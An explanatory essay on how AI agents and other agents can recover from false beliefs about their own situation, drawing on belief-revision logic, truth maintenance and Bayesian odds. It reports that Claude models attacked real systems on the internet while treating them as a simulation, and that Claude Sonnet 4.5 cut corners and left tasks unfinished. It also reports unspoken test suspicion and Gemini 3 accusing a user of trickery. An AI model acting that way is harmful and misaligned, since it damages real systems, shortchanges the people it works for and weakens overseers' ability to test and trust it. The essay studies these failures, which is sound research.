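# Can an agent correct false beliefs about its own situation without an outside reset?

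## What a false belief about one's own situation is, and what counts as recovery

A situational belief is an agent's belief about its own circumstances: who or what it is, what time it is, where it is, what it can do, what it has already done, and whether the things around it are real. An agent here is anything, whether a person or a computer program, that acts towards goals based on what it believes. Agents sometimes hold false situational beliefs. Someone waking from a long coma may be wrong about the date by years, and a program may redo a job that it finished an hour ago. Such mistakes are hard to correct because the agent has to find them with the same judgement that they have already affected. Philosophers, logicians and, more recently, AI agent researchers have asked when an agent can do this on its own, and when it needs a fresh start or a correction from someone else.

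Philosophers usually study a related kind of belief, self-locating belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains as belief about where one stands in the world rather than about what the world is like. The standard example comes from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess." In another of Perry's cases, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in a library and reads a biography of himself without learning who he is. David Lewis gives a more extreme case, in which two gods know every fact about their world but neither knows which of the two he is.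 A full and true description of an agent's circumstances can therefore fail to correct its false belief about its situation if the agent does not realise that the description is of itself.

### Six kinds, and how they differ from ordinary errors

Most recent examples come from language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue any text they receive, and from agents built on them. An agent can be wrong about its identity. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026), experimenters gave AI agents a false statement about the colour of their own bodies while a mirror showed the true one, and the best model, GPT 5.1, scored only 0.52 on task success. An agent can also be wrong about time. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it what year it was in November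 2025. The model's training text ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection. An agent can be wrong about place too, like a hiker on the wrong trail. The lost hiker in Perry's paper sets off only once he believes that "this is the Mt. Tallac trail".

An agent's mistakes about its own powers can also affect its work. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI company Cognition saw Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished because it believed it was running out of room for text, even when it had plenty left. An agent can also be wrong about its past actions. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) traced some failed runs to notes that presented a partial result as complete. And an agent can be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer recounts that Gemini 3, while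 editing nonfiction about recent events, reasoned that it had to treat the text as fiction with a 2025 date.

An ordinary factual error, such as a wrong melting point for lead, usually has little effect on an agent's other beliefs, but a false belief about its own situation changes how it interprets later evidence. If an agent believes it is 2024, it will conclude that an article dated 2025 is fake, so accusing Karpathy of trickery was fairly reasonable given that premise. The false belief also changes which actions seem permitted. In 2026, several Claude models attacked real systems on the open internet. Anthropic reported that July that the models had treated these systems as part of a simulated exercise.

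The line between false beliefs about one's own situation and other false beliefs is not sharp. A doctor's wrong diagnosis also affects how the doctor interprets later symptoms and which treatments seem acceptable. But a belief about one's own situation can bear on whether any observation is genuine and whether any action has real effects, so it can affect nearly everything the agent believes or does. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes why this matters over a long task. An agent cannot see the true state of its environment directly, so it works from a "belief state", a subjective picture that it updates at every step. An error in that picture can pass into the next plan, the next action and the agent's memory of both.

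### How a language-model agent keeps track of its situation

A language model writes one token, a short piece of text, at a time. Its context is the text it can read as it writes, including its own earlier output, and its context window is the maximum length of that text. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, store what it learned in training and normally stay fixed while it works. Information about the current job is in the context, so a fresh copy of the model has the same weights but none of the history.

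Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in software that carries out its commands, such as searching the web or running a program, and adds the results to the context. The part of the context that reports the agent's actions and their results is its record, which may not match the actual state of the world. Many models also reason in writing before they answer or act. This chain of thought stays in the context, at least for a while, so the model can use a mistaken conclusion as a premise a few lines later.

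Long jobs overflow the context window, and developers deal with this by compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. When the context nears its limit, typically at 90–95%, the software has the model summarise its work, deletes the old text and starts a fresh context from the summary. The agent can still open files it saved to disk, but it loses anything else that the summary leaves out. In a programming test whose instructions contained three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

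In resampling, by contrast, researchers cut off a finished run at some point, often edit the text up to there, and rerun the model from that point many times to see how often it does the same thing. Anthropic, which used the method to study its 2026 incidents, names two weaknesses. The edited text never quite reproduces the original conditions, and a model may continue behaving badly because the transcript already contains bad behaviour.

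### What "belief" can mean for a language model

Not everyone agrees that language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational* (2024) argues that people can learn about the world from a system that stores information without believing it, as they do from an encyclopedia. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief, but leaves open whether any state in a language model meets them.

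A more practical test is whether talk of beliefs helps to predict behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They then tested whether a single number per case, *z*, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision their formula is logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), where logit means the logarithm of the odds, so the stronger the belief, the more likely the matching choice. The predictions ranked the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift as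 a model reasons, so it can be useful to distinguish what one running copy believes from what the underlying model believes.

Those cases concerned patients, players and experiments. A further doubt arises when a model describes its own situation. *Who Put the I in AI* (2026) argues that a sentence beginning with "I" is a report about the system only if "I" refers to that system. Moreover, self-descriptions that change with the framing of the question cannot all be evidence about one thing.

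Researchers therefore look at the model's statements, its actions, and its activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works). The results often conflict. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, walk through a nine-by-nine grid to fetch a key and open a door. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that decode the agent's position from its activations, and measured how far each action's expected value fell short of the best action's under the decoded belief. After the model reasoned, its actions fit the decoded belief better, with the average shortfall dropping from 0.467 to 0.268. But the decoded belief also became less precise, as the probes' accuracy at identifying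 the exact square fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The probes read only a few tokens, however, and may have missed information held elsewhere.

What a model writes can also differ from its internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model describes activations in words and another tries to reconstruct the activations from those words. On a test of destructive behaviour in coding, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. The descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes include details that are plainly absent from the text the model was processing.

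The three measures can conflict for ordinary reasons. A model's answer to a question about its situation is a new piece of text, and it depends on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?" often drew different replies. A model may also settle on an action before it states one. In the grid, the model's preferred move stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning at the median, and nearly always before the text announced a choice. And information that a researcher can decode from activations may not affect what the model does. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone. It seems safest to speak of a false belief without qualification only where the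 three measures agree, and otherwise to name the measure.

### Four steps and four outcomes

An agent recovers when it gives up a false belief about its own situation, adopts the true one because of evidence, and revises what it built on the false one. Recovery takes four steps, and agents fail at each.

To correct a false belief, an agent must first encounter contrary evidence and then recognize it as contrary. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of AI agents. On one benchmark, the agents came across the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. On another, they read documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Agents may sometimes have held back because using the solution seemed like cheating, so the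 gap between finding and using solutions is an upper limit on how often they failed to recognize what they had found.

Next the belief has to change. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 cases in which an agent in a simulated household ignored what it had just seen. For example, an agent kept looking for a knife after seeing one on the table in front of it. They compared how the model leaned between "yes" and "no" on the relevant question at three moments. Before acting, the agent had no strong view. After acting, but before seeing the result, it held a confident false belief. Seeing the result moved the belief slightly towards the truth but not far enough to correct it, which Wang and colleagues call belief inertia. When they added a description of the true state to the context, the belief became correct and success rates rose, so the agents could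 act on a correct belief once they had one.

Last, the agent has to repair the consequences of the false belief. Someone who learns that it is 2025 still has to review the appointments they made for 2024. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on computer tasks after secretly falsifying an assumption behind a known solution, for instance by making a writable directory read-only. On one set of tasks, the average success rate across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The better models diagnosed the problem and made a new plan, while weaker ones more often repeated what had failed and gave up early.

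An episode of false belief can end in four ways. One is recovery. Another is persistence, where the agent keeps the belief, perhaps explaining the contrary evidence away. In drift, the belief drops out of play without the agent ever registering that it was false: the task moves on, or the passage that carried the belief disappears from the context. In a confabulated repair, the agent returns to normal behaviour on the strength of an invented account of what went wrong, as when an AI shopkeeper that had taken itself for a human put the episode down to an April Fool's joke. (Confabulation is a false account of one's own past or motives, given sincerely and without awareness that it is made up.)

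It may be impossible to tell recovery from drift or confabulated repair by behaviour alone. Drift leaves nothing in the agent's memory to mark the old belief as false, so the belief can return. A confabulated repair gives the agent a new false belief about its own past. Resampling offers a partial check. If researchers delete the contrary evidence, rerun the agent, and find that it drops the false belief just as often, the evidence did not cause the correction.

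### What counts as an outside reset

Recovery differs from an outside reset in who works out that the belief is false. The source of the evidence cannot separate them, because all evidence about the world comes from outside the agent. In an outside reset, someone else makes the correction by clearing the agent's context, restoring an earlier state, retraining it, or telling it the truth.

A surprising tool result, such as an error message about a read-only directory, is not a reset, because the agent still has to infer what has changed. Singh and colleagues likewise count as adaptation only what an agent manages without human guidance about the change. Gemini 3 is a mixed case. A person had to give it access to live information, but it then "saw the year for itself", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, and accepted the date.

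With a user's remark, the content decides. "Check the date on that file" points to evidence. "It is 2025" states the truth and is an attempted reset, which can fail, as Karpathy's did. A reset can also do part of the work and leave the rest. Singh and colleagues ran a version of their tasks that disclosed the change but gave no advice on how to respond, and defined the recovered fraction as

(P_disclosed − P_undisclosed) / (P_original − P_undisclosed),

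where each P is a success rate. A value near 1 means that finding out was the main obstacle, and a value near 0 that the agent could not adapt even when it knew. Disclosure won back a substantial part of the loss across models, but the agents still had to repair their plans themselves.

Automatic compaction wipes the old context, but it is usually not an outside reset, because the model writes the summary itself and no one checks the beliefs that go into it. Min and Chen found that 67.7% of the unfinished tasks listed in one widely used type of summary had no source in anything the environment had reported, and that in 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. After compaction, the agent cannot tell such entries from established facts. Compaction can also remove a false belief by accident. Anthropic asked the model the same kind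 of question at many points in one of its 2026 transcripts, and the share of answers admitting possible real-world effects jumped from near zero to about 40% just after a compaction. A belief that disappears this way has drifted. Compaction becomes an outside reset only if something other than the agent removes the false entries, as a separate judging model does in Min and Chen's remedy, and only for the entries removed.

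The hardest case to classify is a second copy of the agent. Any recovery is the agent's own if it decides to consult the copy and weighs the reply, because it is then using the copy as a tool. It is a reset if the surrounding software runs the copy and imposes its verdict. There is some reason to expect a copy to help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study of 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when these came from someone else, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. In the Anthropic transcript, fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the tool results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly said so at about 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat favors the copies, because the researchers asked them directly but counted only what the original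 volunteered.

However, a fresh view does not always help. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) re-analyses an experiment with 150 known errors in 30 pieces of work. It finds no significant difference between review in a fresh session, which scored 28.6% on F1, and review in the original session, which scored 27.1%. F1 rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. We also shouldn't expect a copy to correct a mistake that lies in the weights. A fresh Gemini 3 without internet access would presumably have got the year wrong too.

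## What contradiction can do: the logic of belief revision

When an agent recognises evidence against something it believes, it has to give up a belief, but logic alone does not determine which one. An agent that believes it saved a file and then finds the folder empty could conclude that the save failed, or that the folder does not show everything it contains. The best-known theory of how a rational agent should choose is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

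### AGM theory

AGM theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains everything that follows from it. Logicians write Cn(A) for all the consequences of a set A, so K = Cn(K). No real agent works out all the consequences of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what an agent is committed to believing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). Real agents overlook contradictions that this idealised agent would notice, as the household agents did when they kept looking for a knife in plain view. The theory therefore applies only once an agent has recognised the evidence as contrary.

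A belief set can change in three ways. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p,

where ¬p means "not p". The agent stops believing the opposite of what it has learned, and then adds what it has learned.

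Contraction is the hard part, because there is usually more than one way to do it. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's method is to list the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, select the best of them, and keep only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. They proved that this method yields exactly the contractions that satisfy a set of postulates Gärdenfors had proposed earlier. Revision has six basic postulates of its own:

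| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes what it has just learned. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond p and what follows from p and its old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing. |
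| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The agent does not end up contradicting itself. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the evidence makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates link revision by "p and q" to revision by p alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent satisfies the postulates even if it forgets everything else it believed whenever it learns something that contradicts its beliefs. After seeing the empty folder, such an agent would believe only that the folder was empty. It would lose its false belief about the file, but it would also forget what it was working on, much as if someone had cleared its context.

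### The empty folder

Suppose that an agent's save command failed, but the tool issued a receipt anyway. The agent starts with three beliefs, where the arrow means "if … then":

- r: my record contains a receipt for saving this file.
- r → s: save receipts are reliable, so if there is a receipt, I saved the file.
- s → f: saved files appear in the folder, so if I saved the file, it is there.

The agent infers s, "I saved the file", and from that f, "the file is in the folder". Then it looks, and the folder is empty. Since the three beliefs together imply f, at least one of them has to go, and giving up any one is enough. There are therefore three minimal revisions:

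| The agent gives up | It now believes | "I saved the file" |
|---|---|---|
| s → f (saved files appear in the folder) | I saved the file, but the folder does not show it. | stays |
| r → s (save receipts are reliable) | The receipt was wrong, and I did not save the file. | goes |
| r (there is a receipt) | I never had a receipt for this file, and I did not save it. | goes |

Each revision is consistent, because the middle column describes a situation in which the two remaining beliefs and the observation are all true. The evidence is also the same in each case. Only the second revision is correct, but the postulates give no reason to choose it over the others.

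AGM theorists settle the choice by entrenchment, a ranking of how strongly the agent protects each belief from being given up. Writing p < q for "p is less entrenched than q", a belief q survives the contraction of K by p only if p < (p ∨ q), where ∨ means "or". (The exception is when p is a logical truth, which no agent can give up.) Applied to the empty folder, this definition and the standard postulates for entrenchment give a simple result. The agent goes on believing that it saved the file exactly when

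(s → f) < (s ∨ f).

Once the agent finds the folder empty, s ∨ f amounts to "I saved it", and s → f to "I didn't save it". The agent keeps whichever of these it held more firmly beforehand, or suspends judgement if it held them equally firmly. Whether it gives up the false belief therefore depends only on entrenchment.

So the source of the ranking matters. Gärdenfors suggested ranking beliefs by how much they explain, which usually means keeping general laws and giving up single facts. Here, the agent would keep both rules and decide that it never had a receipt. It would stop believing that it had saved the file, but only by adopting a new false belief about its own record. People tend to do the opposite. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) reports user studies in which most participants explained an inconsistency in a way that changed or discarded a general rule and kept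 the particular facts. An agent that did the same could still revise the wrong rule, because only one of its two general rules is at fault.

### Belief bases and truth maintenance

A belief set does not distinguish beliefs an agent holds independently from those it inferred. Sven Ove Hansson and other logicians therefore studied belief bases, which are sets of sentences that need not contain all their consequences. The agent changes the base, and an inferred belief disappears when it loses its support.

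Suppose one agent has the base {r, r → s, s → f} and infers s, "I saved the file". A second agent has the same base but has also written down s as a separate fact, so the two have identical belief sets. If both learn that the receipt was for a different file, the first stops believing that it saved this one, because it no longer has any reason to, while the second goes on believing it. A summary written during compaction can turn the first kind of agent into the second if it keeps the conclusion and leaves out the receipt.

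Bases also avoid an odd consequence of AGM contraction. Under the postulate of Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, an agent that gives up p and then accepts it again regains all its original beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that it saved a report as a PDF, and then stops believing that it saved the report at all. If it later learns that it saved the report in some format, Recovery requires it to believe again that it saved a PDF, although nothing it has learned supports that.

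Computer scientists reached a similar idea earlier, when Jon Doyle developed truth maintenance systems in 1979. These are programs that keep track of an agent's reasons while the agent does the reasoning. With the saved file, such a program would work as follows:

1. Each time the agent draws a conclusion, the program records what it drew the conclusion from. This record is a justification. Here s rests on r and r → s, and f rests on s and s → f. Suppose the agent has also concluded from s that it can safely delete its draft.
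2. The program traces every conclusion back to its assumptions, meaning the beliefs that the agent did not infer from others. Both "I saved the file" and "I can delete the draft" rest on {r, r → s}. "The file is in the folder" rests on {r, r → s, s → f}.
3. The agent reports that the folder is empty, which contradicts f. The program marks {r, r → s, s → f} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all hold.
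4. The agent picks an assumption to drop, and the program withdraws everything that rests on it and has no other support. If the agent drops r → s, it also loses the beliefs that it saved the file and that it can delete the draft. If it drops s → f, it keeps both, and may delete its only copy.

Doyle's program kept one consistent set of current beliefs and had to revise it whenever the agent changed its mind. The version in de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it, so an agent can keep several incompatible accounts of its situation at once. A contradiction rules out one combination of assumptions without affecting unrelated beliefs.

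This is more useful to an agent in doubt, because the agent can look for evidence before it commits itself. De Kleer had worked on a program that looked for faults in electronic circuits, starting from the assumption that each component was working. When a measurement contradicted a prediction, one of the components the prediction depended on had to be faulty, and the best next measurement was the one that would reveal most about the assumptions still in doubt. The agent with the empty folder could do something similar by saving a second file with a different tool. If that file appears, the folder is probably working, and the agent has more reason to doubt the receipt.

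Truth maintenance largely automates the last step of recovery, which is repairing the consequences of the false belief. But it depends on correct records. According to *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), the older systems settled how to spread a retraction "given correct justifications". Even with correct records, finding the smallest set of deletions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

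Developers have recently begun to build similar systems for the memories of language-model agents, whose justifications are usually unstated or buried in ordinary prose. In *PACMI* (2026), a language model has to infer which stored memories a new piece of evidence affects, and it can get this wrong. The system keeps outdated memories because they still correctly answer questions about the past. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) ties an agent's memories to what they depend on. It points out that the usual tests of agent memory check whether a memory was right when the agent wrote or recalled it, but not whether it is still safe to act on. *Keep Your Receipts* tests a model's account of its own reasons by removing the evidence the model says supports a conclusion, then having it derive the conclusion again. If the model still reaches the conclusion when it shouldn't, the stated reasons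 were wrong.

### Repeated and rejected evidence

AGM theory covers a single revision, but an agent usually gets a series of observations. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, showed that the AGM postulates allow unreasonable responses to such a series, and proposed four more:

- If q ⊢ p (q implies p), then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Learning something general and then something more specific has the same result as learning only the specific thing.
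- If q ⊢ ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. If later information contradicts earlier information, the result is as if the earlier information had never arrived.
- If K ∗ q ⊢ p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q ⊢ p. If the agent would believe p after learning q, then learning p beforehand does not change that.
- If K ∗ q ⊬ ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q ⊬ ¬p. If learning q would not make the agent reject p, it still won't after the agent has learned p.

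The idea behind all four is that learning p makes situations where p is true more plausible relative to the rest, but does not change the ranking among the situations where p is true. So if the agent with the empty folder thinks "saved but not showing" is the likeliest explanation, it will still think so after looking at the folder ten more times. It needs an observation that distinguishes the explanations, such as an error message from the save tool.

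The postulate about contradictory information can also make an agent discard too much. Suppose an agent with no prior view reads a single message saying that it saved both a report and its appendix, and then learns that it did not save the report. Under the postulate, it must also give up its belief that it saved the appendix.

The Darwiche–Pearl postulates apply to an agent's whole epistemic state, not just its list of beliefs, as *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) stresses. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, show why the list is not enough. Two agents may both believe p and q, then learn that at least one of these claims is false. Each keeps the claim it held more firmly, which may be p for one agent and q for the other. So if a summary preserves an agent's conclusions but not how firmly it held them, the agent may respond differently to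 the next piece of evidence.

All of this assumes Success, the postulate that an agent always accepts what it has just learned. Friedman and Halpern doubt that an agent should always do so. A scientist who thinks heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and sees two books of different weights land together, will probably want to repeat the experiment before changing her mind. They also argue that Success fails for beliefs about the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a colleague tells an agent, "The save failed, and you don't believe that it did." This may be true, but it becomes false if the agent accepts it, because the agent then believes that the save failed.

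Several theories therefore let an agent reject evidence. In semi-revision, the agent adds the new sentence to its belief base, then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of its old beliefs. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts only sentences from a set it regards as credible and ignores any others. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of what it is told. Friedman and Halpern also describe how to keep Success while allowing for unreliable sensors, by separating the reading from the thing it measures. The agent accepts that its file listing came back empty, but treats "the folder is empty" as a separate conclusion it can reject. This adds "listings are accurate" to the beliefs in conflict, and giving up that belief becomes a fourth minimal revision.

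Screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, shows the danger of rejecting evidence most clearly. The agent has a core of beliefs that it never gives up, and it accepts new information only if it is consistent with that core. If "I saved the file" belongs to the core, the agent will accept that the folder is empty and conclude that something is wrong with the folder. If "saved files appear in the folder" is in the core too, the agent will refuse to believe that the folder is empty. It will reject any evidence that conflicts with these beliefs, so only someone who changes the core can correct it. While it was offline, Gemini 3 treated its belief about the year in much the same way.

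Accepting everything is not safe either. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on four reasoning benchmarks, tool output helped language models when their initial belief was weak and made them worse when it was strong. An agent that accepted every tool result would lose some correct beliefs about its situation along with the false ones. Probability theory addresses how much weight a piece of evidence deserves.

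### Consistency without truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief revision theory as focused "on consistency rather than truthfulness". An agent that blames the folder resolves its contradiction just as well as one that blames the receipt. It may even end up worse off, since it now has a false belief about folders as well as one about the file, and another empty folder will no longer contradict its beliefs.

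Learning theorists study which methods lead to the truth. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) applies their approach to minimal revision, in which an agent accepts new information but otherwise changes its state of belief as little as possible. The method always succeeds when a finite number of observations can settle the question with certainty. In other cases, whether an agent reaches the truth depends on which possibilities it found plausible at the start. Some of the guarantees no longer hold if observations can be wrong, as a false receipt is.

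A false belief may also never produce a contradiction. If the agent had no view on whether saved files appear in the folder, finding the folder empty would not contradict anything it believed. By Vacuity, it would add "the folder is empty" to its beliefs and go on thinking that it had saved the file. Contradiction can expose a false belief only when that belief, together with others the agent holds, implies something the agent can check.

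### Tests of language models

Researchers can test whether language models change their answers when these theories say they should, even though the models do not store their beliefs as a ranked list of sentences. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, gave small models a set of premises and a question, then changed one premise and asked again. The change added or removed support for the conclusion, introduced a fact that defeated the conclusion, or was irrelevant. For questions that a model first answered correctly, Dhanda measured how often it kept its answer when it should have changed it (inertia) and how often it changed its answer when it should have kept it (over-flipping).

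Qwen3-1.7B answered 66.7% of the original questions correctly but only 46.7% after the change, with an inertia rate of 60%. It got every case right when the new premise supported the conclusion, but none when the change removed support for the conclusion or defeated it. In AGM terms, it could expand its beliefs but not contract them. Phi-4-mini did much better, falling only from 95% to 85%, with 20% inertia and 10% over-flipping. These figures come from only 20 to 30 episodes per model. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters and could not reason in writing before answering, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

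*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reports a much larger test, which ran nine models through 900 conversations containing 18,390 questions. Each conversation began with general rules about things with invented names, so that a model could not answer from memory. The model then received one fact at a time and had to say whether a given conclusion still held. Some conversations used default rules, which hold unless there is an exception. Others used categories whose members inherit the category's properties unless something blocks the inheritance. An algorithm computed the correct answer at every turn.

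Nearly all the models handled supporting facts better than contrary ones. The gap was largest for GPT-5.1 on default rules. After accepting a conclusion, it was right about 97% of the time when a new fact supported that conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when the new fact defeated it. That is well below chance for a question with three possible answers, so GPT-5.1 may have been interpreting the rules differently from the algorithm, not just keeping its earlier answer. Its gap was 25 percentage points on inherited properties, compared with 94 on default rules.

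Some models recognised that a fact counted against a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer about the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. An agent like this might agree that the empty folder counts against its having saved the file, and then report that it saved the file. However, the labels may overstate what the models understood. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked for the label after the answer. When they asked some of the models for the label first, most of those models labelled facts much less accurately, and Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 26.4%.

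The models also differed in how often they changed beliefs unrelated to the question. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer on such facts 36% of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so less than 1% of the time. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test closer to truth maintenance. Partway through a game, the software corrects one earlier observation, and the model should revise only what depended on it. In a separate task, the model has to identify which observations it could drop and still reach the right answer.

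Written reasoning seems to help a good deal, at least in Qwen3-32B, where turning it on cut the gap between supporting and defeating facts on default rules from 67 percentage points to less than one. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap on the same kind of rules was 67 points. Sadhu and colleagues tested only these two models with reasoning, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

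## When evidence can shift a confident belief, and when it cannot

Entrenchment settles which of two beliefs an agent keeps, but not how much evidence it would take to change its mind. Probability theory gives an exact answer. If an agent assigns probabilities to its beliefs, Bayes' rule determines how far each piece of evidence should move them. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

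Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the evidence seems.

### The simulation hypothesis in numbers

Take an agent that believes its surroundings are a staged test. Some models report this belief with great confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025), relays a user's report that Gemini 3 often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment at 99% or more. (Asked during a casual coding task whether it was in an evaluation, it gave her figures between 10% and 65%, so the numbers are not very stable.)

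Suppose an agent is 99% confident that its world is simulated, so the odds that it is real are 1 to 99. It then makes five observations, each three times likelier if the world is real. If the observations are independent, the ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, and the odds become 243 to 99. The agent should now assign a probability of about 71% to the world being real. But if each observation is only 1.05 times likelier in a real world, the agent needs about 95 of them before it should consider "real" more likely than "simulated".

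| Confidence in "simulated" | Likelihood ratio of each observation | Observations needed to pass even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 5 |
| 99% | 1.05 | 95 |
| 99.9999% | 3 | 13 |
| 99.9999% | 1.05 | 284 |
| 100% | any finite ratio | no number is enough |

Weak evidence is a bigger obstacle here than strong confidence. At a likelihood ratio of 3, raising the agent's confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds only eight observations to the number needed to shift its belief. Keeping confidence at 99% but lowering the ratio to 1.05 adds ninety. If the agent is completely certain, no evidence can shift its belief, because the odds of "real" are zero and multiplying them by any ratio still gives zero.

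### "An elaborate simulation would show me this too"

An agent can dismiss almost any evidence by arguing that a good enough simulation would look the same. If this argument is right, P(E | simulated) equals P(E | real), so the likelihood ratio is one and the agent should not change its mind. Whether the argument is right depends on how common good simulations are.

Suppose the agent thinks 10% of simulations are elaborate and the rest are crude. It runs a search and gets detailed, consistent results, which it would expect 90% of the time in the real world or an elaborate simulation, and 10% of the time in a crude one. The probability of such results in a simulation of unknown quality is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the real world is 0.9 / 0.18 = 5. The search is good evidence that the world is real, even though an elaborate simulation would be just as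 likely to produce the same results.

But a second search of the same kind has a ratio of only 1.8, and a third about 1.1. Each success makes it less likely that the agent is in a crude simulation, but nothing it sees counts against an elaborate one. The combined ratio can never exceed 10, which is one divided by the share of simulations that are elaborate. An agent that starts out 99% confident that it is in a simulation can therefore never become more than about 9% confident that its situation is real, however often it searches. If it thought only one simulation in a thousand was elaborate, that limit would be about 91%.

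So the inference is sound if the agent had good reason beforehand to expect elaborate simulations, for instance because it knows that its developers test it on copies of real systems. But an agent that believes it is in a simulation because crude tests are common makes a mistake if it then assumes an elaborate one whenever it has to explain what it sees. It also can't conclude that a simulation would show it something just because a simulation could. If a simulation could show anything, the probability is spread over all those possibilities, so any particular one may be unlikely.

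An agent can sometimes get stronger evidence by choosing what to check. Consistent answers to a long series of unplanned questions about recent events are much harder to fake than an error page, so their likelihood ratio should be higher. This does not help an agent whose false belief gives it no reason to check.

### Two safeguards and their limits

The usual protection against the zero in the table's last row is Cromwell's rule, under which an agent assigns a probability of 0 or 1 only to logical truths and falsehoods. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested assigning a small probability even to the moon being made of green cheese.

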